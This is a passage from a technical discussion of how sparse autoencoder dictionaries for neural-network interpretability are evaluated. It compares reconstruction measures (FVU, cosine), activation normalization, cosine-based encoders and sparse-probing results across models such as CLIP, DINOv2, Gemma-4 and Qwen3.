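| Dictionary | CLIP FVU | CLIP c | DINOv2 FVU | DINOv2 c | Gemma-4 FVU | Gemma-4 c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit (MP-SAE) | 0.061 | 0.969 | 0.142 | 0.926 | 0.145 | 0.924 |
| Nested widths (ArchMSAE) | 0.107 | 0.945 | 0.222 | 0.882 | 0.215 | 0.885 |
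| TopK | 0.110 | 0.944 | 0.203 | 0.895 | 0.192 | 0.899 |
| Nested sparsity (ActMSAE) | 0.112 | 0.942 | 0.232 | 0.877 | 0.205 | 0.891 |
| Explicit hierarchy (H-SAE) | 0.115 | 0.941 | 0.265 | 0.856 | 0.217 | 0.945 |
| Weighted groups (EWG-SAE) | 0.136 | 0.929 | 0.304 | 0.834 | 0.185 | 0.905 |

FVU and cosine give identical rankings on CLIP and on DINOv2. On Gemma-4, five of the six dictionaries fall in the same order on both measures, but the sixth, H-SAE, has the worst FVU and the best cosine.

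For H-SAE on Gemma-4, 1 − c² is 0.107 and the FVU is 0.217. In the other 17 cases, the two values are within 0.004 of each other, as expected when reconstructions are close to the length that minimizes the error. If wrong lengths caused the whole H-SAE difference of 0.110, r and c would differ by about 0.33, and the reconstructions would be either about 0.61 or about 1.28 times as long as the activations.

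H-SAE penalizes the sum of its feature strengths, which could shorten its reconstructions. But it had the same penalty on CLIP and DINOv2, where the two scores match. The published cosine could also be a mistake, or it could be measured from a different origin than the FVU. If the reconstructions had the best length, an FVU of 0.217 would imply a cosine of about 0.885, which would rank H-SAE about last on both measures. A column of norm ratios would show which explanation is right. Until someone computes it, H-SAE's first place on cosine is not good evidence that it finds better directions.

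Grandien and colleagues also use an unusual FVU formula, which divides the variance of each error vector by the variance of the corresponding activation and averages over inputs. The variance of a single vector can only mean the spread across its coordinates, so this formula subtracts each vector's mean coordinate. Converted to an explained fraction, its result on the four-token test is 0.667. Subtracting the mean probably makes little difference in spaces with 768 or more coordinates, and the close match between FVU and 1 − c² supports that.

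A ranking of dictionaries on one model may not hold on another. EWG-SAE is last on CLIP and DINOv2 but second on Gemma-4 by FVU, so anyone choosing a dictionary design based only on the CLIP and DINOv2 results would have rejected it too early.

Reconstruction was also a poor predictor of feature hierarchy, which the study set out to measure. MP-SAE, which picks features one at a time to explain whatever the earlier ones have missed, had the lowest FVU on all three models. Grandien and colleagues linked features into a hierarchy when a specific feature almost always fired together with a more general one. On CLIP, MP-SAE produced no hierarchy, probably because its selection procedure makes similar features less likely to fire together. ActMSAE ranked fourth on CLIP by FVU, but it was the only design with a substantial hierarchy deeper than two levels.

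### Dictionaries trained on activations of length 1

Some developers scale each activation to length 1 before the dictionary sees it. Gao and colleagues do this after subtracting the activation's mean coordinate. Writing m for the vector with that mean in every coordinate and s for the length of what remains, the steps are

$$z=\frac{x-m}{s},\qquad s=\|x-m\|,\qquad \hat{x}=s\,\hat{z}+m$$

The dictionary receives z and returns ẑ. Its training loss, ‖z − ẑ‖², equals ‖x − x̂‖²/s², the squared relative error measured from m. This loss isn't comparable with the MSE of a dictionary trained on raw activations, even after unit conversion.

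Karvonen et al. and O'Neill et al. divide every activation by one constant, which changes only the units. But the scale s differs from token to token, so no fixed set of weights can compensate for it.

A dictionary has an advantage when evaluated on the loss it was trained on, because raw MSE gives long activations the most weight and relative error doesn't. A paper that reports only the loss its own method was trained on can therefore make that method look better.

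Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, found this pattern in real models. They studied the activation that a model's final matrix turns into a score for every possible next token. That matrix stretches some directions much more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the scores as an equal error in the second.

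One set of dictionaries was trained on the scores and another on the same information with the stretching removed. For three language models, the unstretched coordinates are a rotation of the activation, so squared errors are the same in both. The dictionaries trained on unstretched coordinates reconstructed the unstretched activations better in all 18 combinations of task and sparsity, and those trained on scores reconstructed the scores better in 17. In a smaller test, longer training cut the gap in reconstruction from 0.0198 to 0.0016, so stopping training too early can also account for part of a difference between methods.

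To compare a dictionary trained on unit-length activations with one trained on raw activations, the evaluator should run each on the kind of input it was trained on, convert both reconstructions to raw activation space, and compute all the measures there. Giving a dictionary the wrong kind of input can ruin or distort its scores, as when Delisle and Tan tested OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionary on raw activations.

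Splicing in the reconstruction also requires restoring s and m. If the evaluator forgets this step and m is small, the mistake does not show in the cosine, but r is close to zero.

Restoring the length gives the dictionary an advantage, because s comes from the original activation and not from the active features. A dictionary trained on raw activations has to encode that length in its feature strengths. The advantage is probably small on ordinary tokens, since changing their length had little effect on GPT-2, but it could be larger on extremely long activations. An evaluator can measure it by also splicing in the raw dictionary's reconstructions after rescaling them to the original length.

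### Choosing features by cosine

Papers on sparse dictionaries use cosine similarity in two ways. The use discussed so far compares a finished reconstruction with the original activation, which gives one number per token. Naihin and Stambler use it before reconstruction, to decide which features should fire, by comparing the activation with each feature's encoder direction. With 65,536 features, that gives 65,536 numbers per token.

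An activation can have a high cosine with its reconstruction even if it has a low cosine with every feature used in that reconstruction. If an activation has a cosine of 0.1 with each of 80 features at right angles to one another, the best reconstruction from those features has a cosine of √(80 × 0.01), or about 0.89, with the activation. The best reconstruction from a single feature with a cosine of 0.5 has a cosine of 0.5.

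Their encoder scores feature i by

$$s_i = e^{b}\,\|x_c\|^{a}\cos(x_c,w_i)+b_{enc,i},\qquad x_c=x-b_{dec}$$

where w_i is the feature's encoder direction, scaled to length 1. The exponent a is the learned power of the activation's length from the sentiment comparison, and b is a learned scale. The decoder stays the same.

Training starts with the exponent a at 0 and could raise it to 1, but a stays below 1. When each feature had its own exponent, none exceeded 0.5. At the shared exponent of 0.26, an activation ten times as long as another in the same direction gets scores only about 1.8 times as high, before the encoder bias is applied.

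The exponent matters because the decoder has to rebuild x at full length, even though the next block discards length. In the simplest version, the score was the cosine plus the encoder bias, with no scale. That version had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.009, and 97% of its features never fired.

Naihin and Stambler blame the limited length of the reconstructions. A cosine is at most 1, so 80 active features can produce a vector of length at most 80, while activations at that layer are about 407 long. The real limit is probably much lower, because a length of 80 requires all 80 features to point in the same direction as the activation. If the features are at right angles to each other, their squared cosines add up to at most 1, so the reconstruction has a length of at most 1 unless the encoder bias makes the features stronger.

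The collapse to an FVE of 0.009 comes from an early run at layer 27 with five million training tokens, whereas the final FVE of 0.77 comes from layer 18 with 500 million. The gap between them therefore overstates the effect of the exponent. Runs with the same layer and token count as the early run are better comparisons. Adding only the learned scale b raised FVE to 0.449, with 76% of features dead, and restoring the input's length after decoding gave about 0.55, with none dead. These results still show that a cosine score fails without some way to recover length.

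Giving every feature an independent exponent caused another collapse, at layer 27 with 50 million tokens. Features with larger exponents gained strength on long activations and crowded out the others, and 83% of all features died. Writing each exponent as a shared value plus an individual offset reduced the share of dead features to 0.4%.

The cosine encoder also seems to depend more on stable activation lengths. When Naihin and Stambler randomly rescaled activations by factors between 0.5 and 2 during training, FVE fell by 4.5–5.8% for the cosine encoder and 1.8–3.4% for the standard encoder.

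### Equal reconstruction, unequal features

With these fixes, the cosine encoder reconstructs activations as well as the standard one, but its features do better on a test of whether they match known concepts. In sparse probing, the evaluator takes a labelled concept, such as the language of a passage, finds the feature that best separates the labels, and trains a classifier on that feature alone. Naihin and Stambler used eight datasets. The results for Qwen3-8B at layer 18 are:

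| | Standard | Cosine, shared exponent | Cosine, exponent per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Sparse-probing accuracy | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Features judged interpretable | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |

The splicing scores were also nearly identical. On a scale where 1 means that the model's predictions don't change, the KL scores were 0.984–0.985 and the cross-entropy scores were 0.991–0.993. Neither these scores nor overall FVE showed the large differences between the encoders on the longest quarter of activations.

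The accuracy gap of 14.6 percentage points is much larger than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points. The gap is largest for detecting natural and programming languages, but it is still 9.1 points without those tasks. The 14.6-point gap shrinks to 9.4 points when the classifier can use five features.

Naihin and Stambler attribute about 87% of the gap to concepts that the standard dictionary never learns. They found 8,661 pairs of features, one from each dictionary, that pointed in similar directions and fired on similar tokens. Using only these pairs cut the gap from 14.9 points to 2.0.

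One of their experiments makes that explanation doubtful. They kept a trained dictionary's weights fixed and computed its feature strengths with the other encoder's score. Probing accuracy changed to match the score they used. If a standard dictionary does well when its feature strengths are computed by cosine, its directions must already have contained the concepts. The pairing test can miss this because changing the score changes when a feature fires, so two features with the same direction may not count as a pair.

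The probing method may also explain the gap. Karvonen and colleagues average each feature's strength over all the tokens in a passage before training the classifier. Dot-product strengths grow with activation length, so a few long activations can dominate that average. A cosine score mostly prevents this. The gap may therefore reflect how well a feature's strength measures a concept as much as which concepts the dictionary found. The cosine encoder's features are still more useful for this task, which none of the reconstruction scores predicted.

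A broader comparison by Karvonen and colleagues gave a similar result. Their Matryoshka dictionaries, whose nested groups of features are each trained to reconstruct the activation alone, had lower loss recovered than TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries. But they did best on several tests of whether features capture separate concepts, especially at L0 values from 40 to 200.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin tested the SAEBench metrics by repeating them on the same dictionary, checking them against synthetic dictionaries with known answers, and seeing whether they distinguished between stages of training. He concluded that two of them, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, should not be used to evaluate dictionaries, and that the others are noisier than people had assumed. Matryoshka's lead on Spurious Correlation Removal is therefore weak evidence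 in its favor, though it also led on other tests.

Noise is unlikely to explain a 14.6-point gap in probing accuracy, but the advantage was only 3.4 points on Gemma 2 2B and averaged between 5.3 and 11.7 points across three sizes of Qwen3. To tell a gap of a few points from noise, an evaluator needs to train each dictionary several times and run the benchmark repeatedly on each trained copy.
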